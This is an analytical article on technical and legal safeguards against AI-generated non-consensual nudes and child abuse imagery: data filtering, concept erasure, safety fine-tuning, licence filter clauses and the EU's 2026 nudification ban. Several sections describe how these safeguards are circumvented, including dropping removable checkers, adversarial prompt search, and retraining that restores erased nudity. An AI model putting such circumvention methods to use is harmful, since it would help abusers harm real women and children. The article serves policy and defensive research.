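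Even removing all of these files would achieve less now than it would have in 2023. An image-editing model needs only one photograph and no further training, so a user can target someone for whom no variant exists. This may partly explain why nearly all the requests in AI Forensics' test involved people who weren't recognisable.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation counts material that its analysts have found and confirmed. In 2024, 245 of the reports it handled contained AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, up from 51 in 2023. The number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

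These figures are much lower than the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok, but the two can't be compared. That estimate included pictures of children in swimwear, whereas the foundation counts only material it finds that is criminal under British law. Neither figure includes pictures that people make at home and never share.

The foundation's numbers also depend on where its analysts look and what people report to them. Changes in these are unlikely to explain an increase as large as 13 to 3,440 on their own, but a smaller increase could easily result from more reports to the hotline.

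The jump in video is hard to attribute to missing filters, because people could already run open-weight generators without a filter in 2024. But video models became much better and more widely available over the following year. The foundation had already warned in October 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where no one could detect them.

### Filters, capable models and easy access

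Someone who makes an abusive picture on a Space needs a model that can produce it, an app that is easy to reach, and no filter in the way. Taking away any one of these would stop that picture, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. It is more useful to ask how many pictures a filter would have prevented:

pictures prevented = abusive requests × recall × share of refused users who don't succeed elsewhere

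Suppose the 655 requests had gone to a working editor that used Hugging Face's newer prompt filter. At the recall from its own test, the filter would have blocked about 561 of them. If every refused user gave up, it would have prevented about 561 pictures. If half got the picture elsewhere, it would have prevented about 280, and if 90% did, about 56. Nobody has measured how many people look elsewhere, and that number affects the result far more than a few points of recall.

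Users can also turn to commercial websites. Some claim to have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion, and a few charge as little as six cents for a picture. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the main change to 2023, when general-purpose models made it possible to target any woman with a single photo and no technical skill. The three undressing services that eSafety pursued in 2025 had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia alone. Their owner blocked Australian users after the regulator's warning, but those users could try another site.

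Grok is the best evidence that access and safeguards matter even when the model stays the same. Its public output surged after Elon Musk drew attention to its image generation feature, and fell sharply once X limited the feature to paying users. Some of the abuse may have moved to Grok's private app or to other tools, but probably not all of it. Many people who will type a request under a stranger's photo on a social network would not install a generator on their own computer.

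*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the models. It argues that a small number of image generators were chiefly responsible for AI-generated NCII and CSAM, and that a few open-weight video models were following the same pattern in 2025. The image generators' developers had all trained them on web data that included pornography, released the weights, and added too few safeguards. Because the models shared all three features, their popularity with abusers can't show which mattered most. The researchers hold both developers and hosting platforms responsible, since a site that doesn't remove models designed for abuse makes the harm worse.

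The evidence that missing filters are to blame is strongest for Spaces. There, seven of nine leading models fulfilled a plain request, almost no popular app checked its output, and users couldn't have removed a filter. For private copies, a filter's effect depends on how many people leave it on, which the Internet Watch Foundation's figures don't measure either.

Hugging Face could learn more than anyone else by turning on a filter in a random half of the popular image-editing Spaces and recording how many requests the filter refused. Any resulting rise in traffic to the other half would give a first estimate of how many refused users try another app.

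## Can the protection be built into the model instead?

Almost none of the popular apps that AI Forensics examined had a filter, because app makers have to add one themselves. A safeguard that the model's developer trains into the weights, known as an in-weight mitigation, is in every app and local copy without app makers having to add anything.

A mitigation built into the weights is also harder to remove than a separate checker, which Kamachee and colleagues call a weak safeguard for open-weight models because users can disable it. The mitigation consists of slight changes to the same billions of numbers that produce hands, trees and faces, so there is no separate step to skip. To undo it, someone has to train the model further, which requires training images, hardware and some skill. But only one person has to do this if they then share the altered model.

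Developers can build protection in by removing pictures from the training data, or by training the finished model to avoid certain content.

### What LAION-5B contained

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of more than 5 billion images and captions from the web. In December 2023, Stanford researchers announced that it included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They counted at least 1,008 instances in their full report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers checked only part of the collection, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child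 sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) explains, and their hashes could match only known images.

The 1,008 images were about one in every 5 million in a collection of 5 billion. Each one shows the abuse of a child, which is reason enough to remove it. But removing only these images would probably do little to limit what a generator can produce, because the collection also contained plenty of legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children.

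LAION cleaned the collection in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion's public release, but cleaning the data does not change models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. Google had been more cautious, deciding in 2022 not to release its Imagen generator after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the LAION data used to train it.

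### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried a much broader approach for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, using LAION's filter for sexual images to remove adult content in general from the training data. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it could not let people generate both children and pornography, because the combination was a recipe for disaster.

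The filter removed too much. Weights & Biases explains that it left fewer people in the training data, so the model drew people badly, clothed or not. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a less aggressive filter with fewer false positives. The company had trained the model further on the data this filter let through, and anatomy and hands improved. A data filter involves the same tradeoff as a checker, but correcting a mistake requires more training.

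Kamachee and colleagues consider Stable Diffusion 2.0 a success story. They counted sexual content on Civitai made with each generation of the model. The last row of the table is calculated from the ratios they report.

| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual images | More than 179,345 | 128 | About 1,400 times |
| Fine-tuned models for sexual content | 37,075 | 186 | 199 times |
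| Other fine-tuned models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 81 times |

The last row makes the success look smaller, because people also made about 81 times as many ordinary models from the first generation as from the second. Much of the difference in sexual models therefore comes from the second generation's general unpopularity. The share of models made for sexual content still fell clearly, from about a third to a sixth. Some users presumably left because of the filter, but the second generation was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. Anyone who disliked it could keep using the first generation, which people had already downloaded.

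A developer can also filter its training data and still release a model that people use widely for pornography. Alibaba reported that it scored all the training data for its video generator, Wan 2.1, for sexual content and filtered the data. Wan still became the most used open-weight model for sexual videos in several of the communities Kamachee and colleagues studied. Alibaba gave no details of its filtering, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was too loose or users trained the missing content back in.

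This lack of detail is normal. The technical reports for six of ten popular open-weight video models didn't mention data curation, and those for the other four gave it less than a paragraph. EU law requires a public summary of FLUX 3's training data, but Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes more than a billion training images as "safety-filtered" without giving the categories or number of images removed.

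### A controlled test of data filtering

To measure the effect of filtering training data, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator in *No Safe Dose*. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs.) They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them for unsafe images, and used LlavaGuard to assess the images it produced.

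| Training data | Share of generated pictures judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe, as collected | 20.6% |
| No picture that LlavaGuard judged unsafe | 16.6% |
| No picture that any of four classifiers judged unsafe | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none that LlavaGuard judged unsafe | 23.1% |

Filtering the existing collection reduced unsafe output by about a fifth, with no measurable loss of quality. Even with the strictest filter, which used the old Stable Diffusion checker as one of its four classifiers, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. With harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's pictures were unsafe, so the filtering made a difference only with prompts for unsafe content.

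"Unsafe" here includes weapons, hate and disasters, so these rates aren't estimates for NCII or CSAM. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content more than any other category. That makes sense, because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary people and objects.

The researchers also found that the share of unsafe pictures matters more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 8 million pictures and 26.2% when it held 1 million. A developer who doubles the size of a dataset therefore doesn't need a stricter filter, as long as the filter still removes the same fraction of unsafe pictures.

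There is some indirect evidence that developers already filter sexual images. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, but the share showing nudity stayed flat.

### Pictures built from harmless parts

A generator trained on pictures of cats and pictures of top hats can draw a cat in a top hat, even if no such picture was in its training data. This ability is much of what makes image generators useful. It also means that removing CSAM from the training data isn't enough, because a model trained on images of children and on adult sexual content may still be able to combine them.

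The developer therefore has to remove either sexual content or images of children from the training data. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs chose to remove sexual content, which also helps against NCII. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

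Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works to remove pictures of children from training data in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Because generating CSAM is illegal, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children. The best found 94% of them, so it would miss 3 million in a dataset with 50 million.

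The researchers then trained generators on the filtered data. The people in the resulting pictures looked at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model, but a user still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of getting a child with glasses. After they trained a filtered model further on pictures of children, a user needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model.

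Even a filter that removed every image of children from the training data wouldn't stop users from teaching the model to depict them later. The researchers simulated perfect filtering by testing a version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character, but further training taught the model to draw it, even wearing glasses. They concluded that current methods of filtering out children provide "no protection to open-weight models."

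That conclusion applies to people who deliberately teach a model what it lacks, and the filter did make casual misuse somewhat harder. Nobody can legally run the same test with CSAM, and it is uncertain how well glasses stand in for it. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, so a model that can generate glasses may not be able to generate CSAM.

### Training a finished model to avoid something

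Concept erasure changes a model that can already draw the unwanted content. In ordinary training, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out, the program minimises the squared difference between the noise in a picture and the network's estimate of it. For erasure, the developer replaces the true noise with a different target. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use one of the common versions:

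target = e(no prompt) − λ × [e(concept) − e(no prompt)]

loss = [new model's estimate for the concept − target]²

Here e is the original model's noise estimate, and λ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that for one value in the grid, the original model estimates 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 when the prompt names the concept, an increase of 0.20. If λ is 1, the target is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, so the new model learns to move the picture away from the concept by the same amount. If λ is 0, the target is 0.50, so the new model learns to respond to the concept's name as if there were no prompt.

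Other methods change only the attention layers, which connect words to parts of the picture, or calculate new parameters directly with a formula. Many of them tie the erasure to particular words, so related words can still bring the concept back. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), researchers had erased Van Gogh's style from a model, but a request for a painting of a starry night still produced an image that looked like a Van Gogh.

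Erasure can also remove more than intended. Some newer methods use example pictures as well as words, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that these methods may suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

### The FLUX.2 evaluation

Safety fine-tuning has the same aim as concept erasure, and developers can repeat it as testers find new problems. Black Forest Labs did this with its FLUX.2 models and published the results of external testing by Cinder in February 2026.

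Cinder tested five FLUX.2 models and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts that sought NCII or CSAM. Some prompts included uploaded photographs, and some disguised the request. Human labellers judged the images. Black Forest Labs reported that its models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, and 77% to 98% fewer than earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. The small [klein] models, which are the most likely to run on home computers, did best.

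This is more evidence than most developers offer, but Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests, published the results itself and had an obvious interest in doing well. It had also used Cinder's earlier findings to guide its fine-tuning, so the FLUX.2 models, presumably unlike their competitors, had already been adjusted in response to this kind of test.

The company gave each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would produce violations for 6% of the prompts if Hunyuan's rate was 60%, but for only 1% if Hunyuan's rate was 10%. Even 1% would matter on a local copy, where nothing limits the number of attempts.

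Black Forest Labs had filtered the data before training any of these checkpoints, but filtering alone evidently left a good deal for the fine-tuning to suppress. A 77% reduction means that the earlier checkpoint produced about four times as many violations as the final one, and a 98% reduction means 50 times as many.

Black Forest Labs expects the safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power that an abuser needs. That is plausible, but the evaluation didn't measure how well the safeguards resist further training.

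### Gone, or only harder to reach?

A model that no longer draws something when asked may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped responding to the usual words. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. They first used ordinary prompts, then had a program search for other inputs that might bring the concept back. The table covers six of the methods and shows how often a classifier recognised the concept in the images.

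| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The search shows that UCE mostly left the concept in place. The methods that removed it more thoroughly also made the model worse at drawing unrelated things. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts might well choose UCE, because all six methods look successful on those prompts and UCE does the least damage to everything else.

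Even thorough methods failed some of the other tests. With STEREO, the erased concept returned in up to 21% of cases when the edited model had to finish a picture that the original model had started. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) examined UCE and ESD and found that erased objects came back in convincing detail after very little further training.

Nudity matters more for this debate than objects or art styles. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six erasure methods by feeding signals from the original model into the edited one while it generated pictures. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of pictures across the five methods they could test for it, compared with at most 6% when they used random signals. Most art styles and copyrighted characters showed little recovery.

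These results don't prove that the edited models still contained everything they needed to draw nudity, because the signals carried information about the concept and may have supplied part of what came back. The test also requires the original model, which a developer can withhold by publishing only the edited version. But the test does show that a set of sample pictures without nudity isn't evidence that the concept has been removed.

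*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tries to replace such spot checks with a statistical guarantee. The method calculates an upper limit on the probability that an erased concept will return when someone searches for prompts to revive it. That would be useful for a hosted service, but the guarantee covers only prompts, and someone with a local copy can also change the weights.

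### Safeguards meant to survive further training

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it keeps working after someone changes the model's weights. Many owners of local copies change the weights for innocent reasons, such as teaching a generator what their dog looks like, but even this can weaken an erasure. Li and colleagues used the ESD method to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then trained the model on a few pictures of a dog. Attempts to generate a gun succeeded 2% of the time before the dog training and 24% after it. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that erased concepts can return after training on unrelated pictures, and proposes a way to make models more resistant to this.

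Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the attention heads, small units within the attention layers. Some heads barely change when people fine-tune a model, and they tend to return to their original behaviour afterwards, which undoes any erasure that depends on them. The researchers' method therefore erases concepts without changing the 30 most stable heads. With it, the success rate for guns rose only from 0% to 6% after the dog training. The rate rose to 34% when they didn't protect the stable heads.

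They acknowledge that neither their method nor similar ones can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the concept again. Kamachee and colleagues, however, cite a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. That makes abuse harder, but a determined person can continue past 2,500 steps or try a different kind of training.

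Creţu and colleagues propose a standard for how much resistance would be enough:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts that give a good chance of success. The developer chooses t_max, perhaps 20 years. A hosted service can try to make Q very large. For an open-weight model, they argue, t₁ should come close to the effort of training a model from scratch. No published safeguard for image generators appears to come anywhere near that. Once someone shares an altered model, t₁ for everyone else falls to the time needed to download it.

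### What lawful users lose

Stable Diffusion 2.0 drew anatomy poorly because the filter on its training data was too strict, and Stability AI partly fixed the problem. Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality when they removed the 1.2% of pictures that LlavaGuard judged unsafe. Both results can be true, because quality probably depends on how many harmless pictures of people a filter removes along with the unsafe ones. But Friedrich and colleagues measured quality mainly with captions of everyday scenes, which would reveal little about whether a model had become worse at drawing the human body.

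Removing images of children from the training data has odder effects. In experiments by Creţu and colleagues, filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". One had trouble drawing a "playground", presumably because most playground pictures had children in them, so the filter had removed them.

Artists objected to Stable Diffusion 2.0 on principle. A moderator of the Unstable Diffusion community, quoted in The Decoder, argued that "an artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything." Mostaque replied that users could train sexual content back into the model. That is a fair answer to a life-drawing teacher with some technical skill, but anyone who wants to make NCII can also retrain the model.

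Medical images raise a similar problem, though none of these studies measured it. A clinic preparing a leaflet on breast examination needs accurate images of bare breasts. With a separate checker, it could raise the threshold or switch the filter off for that job. A protection built into the weights has no such setting, so the clinic would need a different model or further training.

The user may not know that a safeguard is active. Cinder's labellers recorded whether a model had ignored the prompt, cropped the picture or obscured part of it. All of these can look like ordinary mistakes, whereas the old Stable Diffusion checker at least showed a black square and a warning.

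### How durable is data filtering?

Many researchers expect data filtering to last longer than other safeguards. Erasure and safety fine-tuning suppress an ability the model already has, so further training may only need to restore it. A model trained without sexual images would first have to learn what they look like. This argument is sensible for NCII and CSAM, because filtering works best on content that a model can't generate without training on it.

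The argument is more popular than the evidence from image models warrants. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output from the model trained on fully filtered data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, above the level for the model trained on unfiltered data before fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the models better at drawing everything.

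Filtering still helped after harmless fine-tuning. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated models shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9, so about 70% of the advantage remained. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, almost none of filtering's advantage remained after they deliberately taught the model about children.

None of these studies gave a filtered model and an erased one the same further training to compare how quickly the content returned. Kamachee and colleagues, who favour filtering, acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand how it affects diffusion models' resistance to harmful fine-tuning. The claim that filtering lasts longest is probably right, but it is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

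Developers can use both methods, as Black Forest Labs does, but they have to filter the data first. Stability AI could loosen its filter within weeks by training the finished model on more pictures. If the filter had been too loose, the company could have suppressed the unwanted content afterwards, but it would have had to train a new model from scratch to get one that had never learned that content.

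## What can licences and laws require of a filter the user controls?

A developer can't stop someone who has a local copy from leaving out the filter, but it can make leaving it out a breach of the licence. Governments can also punish people who supply generators that make abusive pictures, or who use them to make such pictures.

### Filter clauses in three licences

Black Forest Labs publishes FLUX.2 [dev] under a non-commercial licence that requires users to run filters or review the images manually. A user who does neither breaches the licence, even if all their images are harmless.

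Stable Diffusion's original licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M of August 2022, restricts what people do with the model. Among other things, it prohibits illegal uses, harming minors and harassing people, and anyone who passes the model on has to include the same restrictions. It doesn't require the safety checker. A user can therefore turn the checker off to make landscapes without breaching the licence, but harassing someone with a generated picture is a breach even if the checker was on and missed it.

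The 4-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 [klein] are licensed under Apache 2.0, which neither requires a filter nor restricts what people make. Using one to make NCII may be a crime, but it doesn't breach the licence.

A filter clause is the easiest of these rules to check when a business runs the model. Black Forest Labs says it may approach known deployers at random, and it can ask a website operator to demonstrate its filter. Checking whether the site's customers have harassed anyone would require the operator's logs and a lot of time.

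The clause requires much less of users at home, who review their own pictures and could claim to have reviewed one just by looking at it on the screen.

### Who would notice a breach?

In early 2026, the Hugging Face page for FLUX.2 [dev] listed 69 Spaces that used the model and 40 variants that other people had published. That is about one public listing for every 2,000 downloads in one month. Even allowing for repeat downloads, most copies clearly run where the company can't see them.

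A licence breach on a private computer is usually discovered only if the user shares a picture or tells someone, or if the police examine the computer. By then the licence hardly matters, because the user may be facing a criminal charge.

The developer can end a user's licence, but the downloaded files keep working. A woman shown in an abusive picture isn't a party to the licence, so she normally can't enforce it. Someone who copied the files from a friend never accepted the terms on Hugging Face, so the developer might have to rely on copyright against that person, and courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Stable Diffusion's licence reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the files contain nothing that would let anyone do so.

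Filter clauses probably influence businesses, which have customers and a reputation to lose. They may also help a developer show that it took precautions, which has mattered more in the EU since the beginning of December.

### What the EU has banned

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps applies whether or not anyone has accepted a licence. It is part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M*). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

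The ban consists of two new points in Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The definition in point (ba) is narrower than the ones most researchers use to test filters. According to recital 12, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, a realistic picture of a partially nude person falls outside the definition if no intimate parts are visible and it shows no sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis would therefore not count. The definition also excludes cartoonish nudes and edits that only brighten an existing intimate photo.

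The duties depend on a person's role. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and supplies it to others under their own name. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make NCII or CSAM.
2. Such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

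A website that advertises undressing falls under the first case. A general image generator, such as a FLUX or Qwen model, can only fall under the second, and only if the model readily makes such pictures and the safeguards aren't good enough.

The AI Act uses the term "deployers" for people who use a system for more than personal purposes, called professional users here. The ban applies to them only if they use a system for the purpose of making NCII or CSAM. According to recital 12, they may do lawful work with a system that lacks proper safeguards, and they don't break the ban if it produces a prohibited picture by accident. An advertising studio can therefore make perfume adverts without the safety checker and not infringe Article 5. The ban doesn't oblige any user, private or professional, to keep a filter running.

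### Is leaving out the checker a "significant technical modification"?

Suppose a company publishes a general image editor that will undress the person in a photograph on a plain request. It comes with a checker that would black out the result, but the user can run the editor without it. The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification". If leaving out the checker counts as one, the company can argue that its system doesn't produce NCII without such a modification, so the ban doesn't apply.

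There is a good case that leaving out the optional checker is not a "significant" change, if that word is meant to distinguish hard changes from easy ones. The user changes none of the generator's parameters and needs no training pictures, and someone who loads the weights into other software may never encounter the checker. Retraining a model to restore something its developer removed is much harder.

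Recital 12 supports this reading. When providers choose safeguards, they have to consider foreseeable ways around them "without significant technical modification." The legislators evidently thought that people could get around some safeguards this way, and not running the checker seems as foreseeable a method as any.

A company could reply that it supplied the generator and checker as one system. Whoever removes the checker changes the design of that system and, with FLUX.2 [dev], may also breach the licence. On this view, whether a change is significant should depend on its effect, and removing the checker has a large effect because the system no longer blocks nudity.

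Older product law is not much help to the company. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires that guards not be easy to bypass, although a saw manufacturer may well blame an owner who unscrews the guard for any injury that follows. A court that took the directive's approach to software would consider how easily people can remove the checker, as well as what happens afterwards.

The European Commission has guidance on a related question, when someone who changes a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties for the change. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) gives the Commission's indicative threshold as a change that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Leaving out a checker uses no training computation, so it would fall below this threshold.

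But if every change below the one-third threshold counted as insignificant, providers would have to guard against almost anything a hobbyist could teach a model at home. The quick home training that Hawkins and colleagues described, which teaches a generator to depict a particular person, falls far below that threshold. A court would need a lower threshold, or one based on skill and effort.

Leaving out a separate checker is probably not a significant technical modification. The company in the example would then have to show that its safeguards are adequate.

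### Is a removable checker "adequate"?

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could take. Many of them do little or nothing on a local copy.

| Measure in recital 12 | On a local copy |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Shapes the weights, though further training can weaken the effect |
| Refusal training | The same |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Work only if the user keeps them |
| Prompt guardrails | Work only if the user keeps them |
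| Content classification and filtering | Work only if the user keeps them |
| Usage restrictions | Remain in the licence, but are hard to enforce |
| Abuse detection | Only where someone else can see the pictures or the app |
| Notice and action (removing things after a complaint) | Only on websites, not on the user's computer |

The recital lists a filter only as an example of what a provider might do. It has a separate test for adequacy, under which the measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited pictures.

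A provider that relied only on a checker would struggle to meet the second requirement, because it can't demonstrate a reduction without knowing how often people leave the checker running. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker might also fail the first, since developers can now choose newer filters that recognise pornography better.

Providers of open-weight models have some arguments in their favour. The measures need only be reasonable for the specific system, and the legislators wrote that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities of image generators. Recital 12 also lists open-source release as a factor in how a provider should respond to reports that users have bypassed its safeguards. A provider that can't change downloaded copies might therefore meet its duty by fixing the next version and warning the deployers it knows about.

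However, that passage concerns corrections after release. The legislators made no similar allowance for the safeguards a model needs at the start, beyond generally requiring them to be reasonable. Even if removable checkers don't count as safeguards, the ban doesn't make every open release of an image editor illegal, because a developer can still filter the training data and fine-tune the model.

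Black Forest Labs did both with FLUX.2 [dev]. It also added filters, required their use in the licence, and paid for outside testing before release. It can reasonably argue that this is the state of the art for an open-weight model, whereas a company that releases a capable editor with only a removable checker has a weak case. The difference comes mostly from how the generator behaves with the filter off, so a careful provider should measure and publish that behaviour.

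The regulation sets no rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible," so it is unclear how low the violation rate has to be. A model that makes a prohibited picture once in 100 attempts would look fairly safe in a small test, but someone at home could keep trying until it made one. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such output, which is stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce," and a recital can't override an article.

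The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new ban on the day the ban began to apply. The official reading could still change, since anyone can comment on the draft until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Even the final version is unlikely to settle how the ban applies to removable checkers. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, which has not had time to rule on such a checker.

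### Open-source licences, and files that may not be "systems"

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, but Article 2(12) excludes systems that fall under the Article 5 ban from that exemption.

The Act separately exempts open-source general-purpose models from some of its duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a licence qualifies only if people may freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, though the Commission accepts specific, proportionate safety terms. A clause requiring a filter might therefore be acceptable. FLUX.2 [dev]'s ban on commercial use is a bigger obstacle to qualifying, because it isn't a safety term. Neither term affects whether the new prohibition applies.

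A more promising defence is that a file of weights isn't an AI system. Recital 97 of the original AI Act says models need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems, and the new ban covers only systems. A file of weights alone might fall outside the ban, while a package with working code and a checker looks much more like a complete system. That would be unfortunate, because a developer could reduce its legal risk by leaving the checker out. The Court might avoid this result by treating weights published for immediate use as a system, especially as Article 5(1a) lists a system's training and architecture among the factors that can make abusive output foreseeable.

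The Act also limits "placing on the market" to supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Black Forest Labs sells hosted models and commercial licences, so it would struggle to argue that its free downloads are unrelated to its business. A student who uploads a modified generator for fun might have a stronger case that the upload isn't commercial.

The ban is less clear about models that were already public. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, and Stable Diffusion has been available since 2022. But according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act*, legislators gave companies until 2 December 2026 to bring their systems into line, which suggests that they meant to include existing ones. A company can make its hosted service and the files on its download page comply, but not the copies that people already have.

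The ban could have more effect on the people who build apps. Someone who takes FLUX.2 [dev], leaves out its filters and offers the result to the public as an image editor will usually be the provider of that editor. Black Forest Labs could point out that it had supplied filters and required their use. The app's author would have no such defence, and an authority could easily establish that the app had no filter. AI Forensics found almost no filters in popular Spaces in June, so many of their authors may need to add them if their apps count as commercial.

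### The private user

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using a system for a personal, non-professional activity, so Stanciuc's statement that anyone who uses an app to make such images is covered is too broad. A man who makes a fake nude from a colleague's photograph on his own computer, for himself, doesn't infringe Article 5, but a website that charges him to make one does.

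He may still be committing a crime under national law, and Parliament and Council state that the ban doesn't prevent prosecution. But EU law doesn't require every country to punish him. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, producing or altering sexual images of someone without consent and then making them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive doesn't cover a picture that never leaves his computer, though national law may.

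EU rules on CSAM are much stricter, with one gap. The 2011 directive requires member states to punish people for producing it, including realistic images of children who don't exist. But it lets them exempt such images if the maker keeps them solely for private use, no real abuse material was used to make them, and there is no risk that they will spread. Legislators wrote this exemption more than a decade before anyone could download a photorealistic image generator. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a dataset that contained known abuse images, so it is doubtful whether their output could meet the condition that no real abuse material was used.

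The ban allows a system designed to make intimate images of consenting adults, provided the supplier has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. This is sensible, because no filter can determine consent from a picture. A website could ask for identification and a signed form. It is hard to see how the developer of a downloadable model could do the same, because it never meets the person in the photograph or learns that the photograph exists.

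### Fines, and the first days of the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
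| Larger company | €300 million | €21 million | €35 million |
| Very large company | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |

A small undressing website might earn more in a year than the maximum fine. For a site like that, an order to shut down is a greater threat. An authority can also order a provider to withdraw a system from the market, but withdrawing an open-weight model would only stop new downloads from the sites that comply.

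National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is responsible when the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. If an independent developer builds an app on someone else's weights, a national authority normally handles the case. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

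Not all of these bodies are well established. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, has an AI Office that is only five months old.

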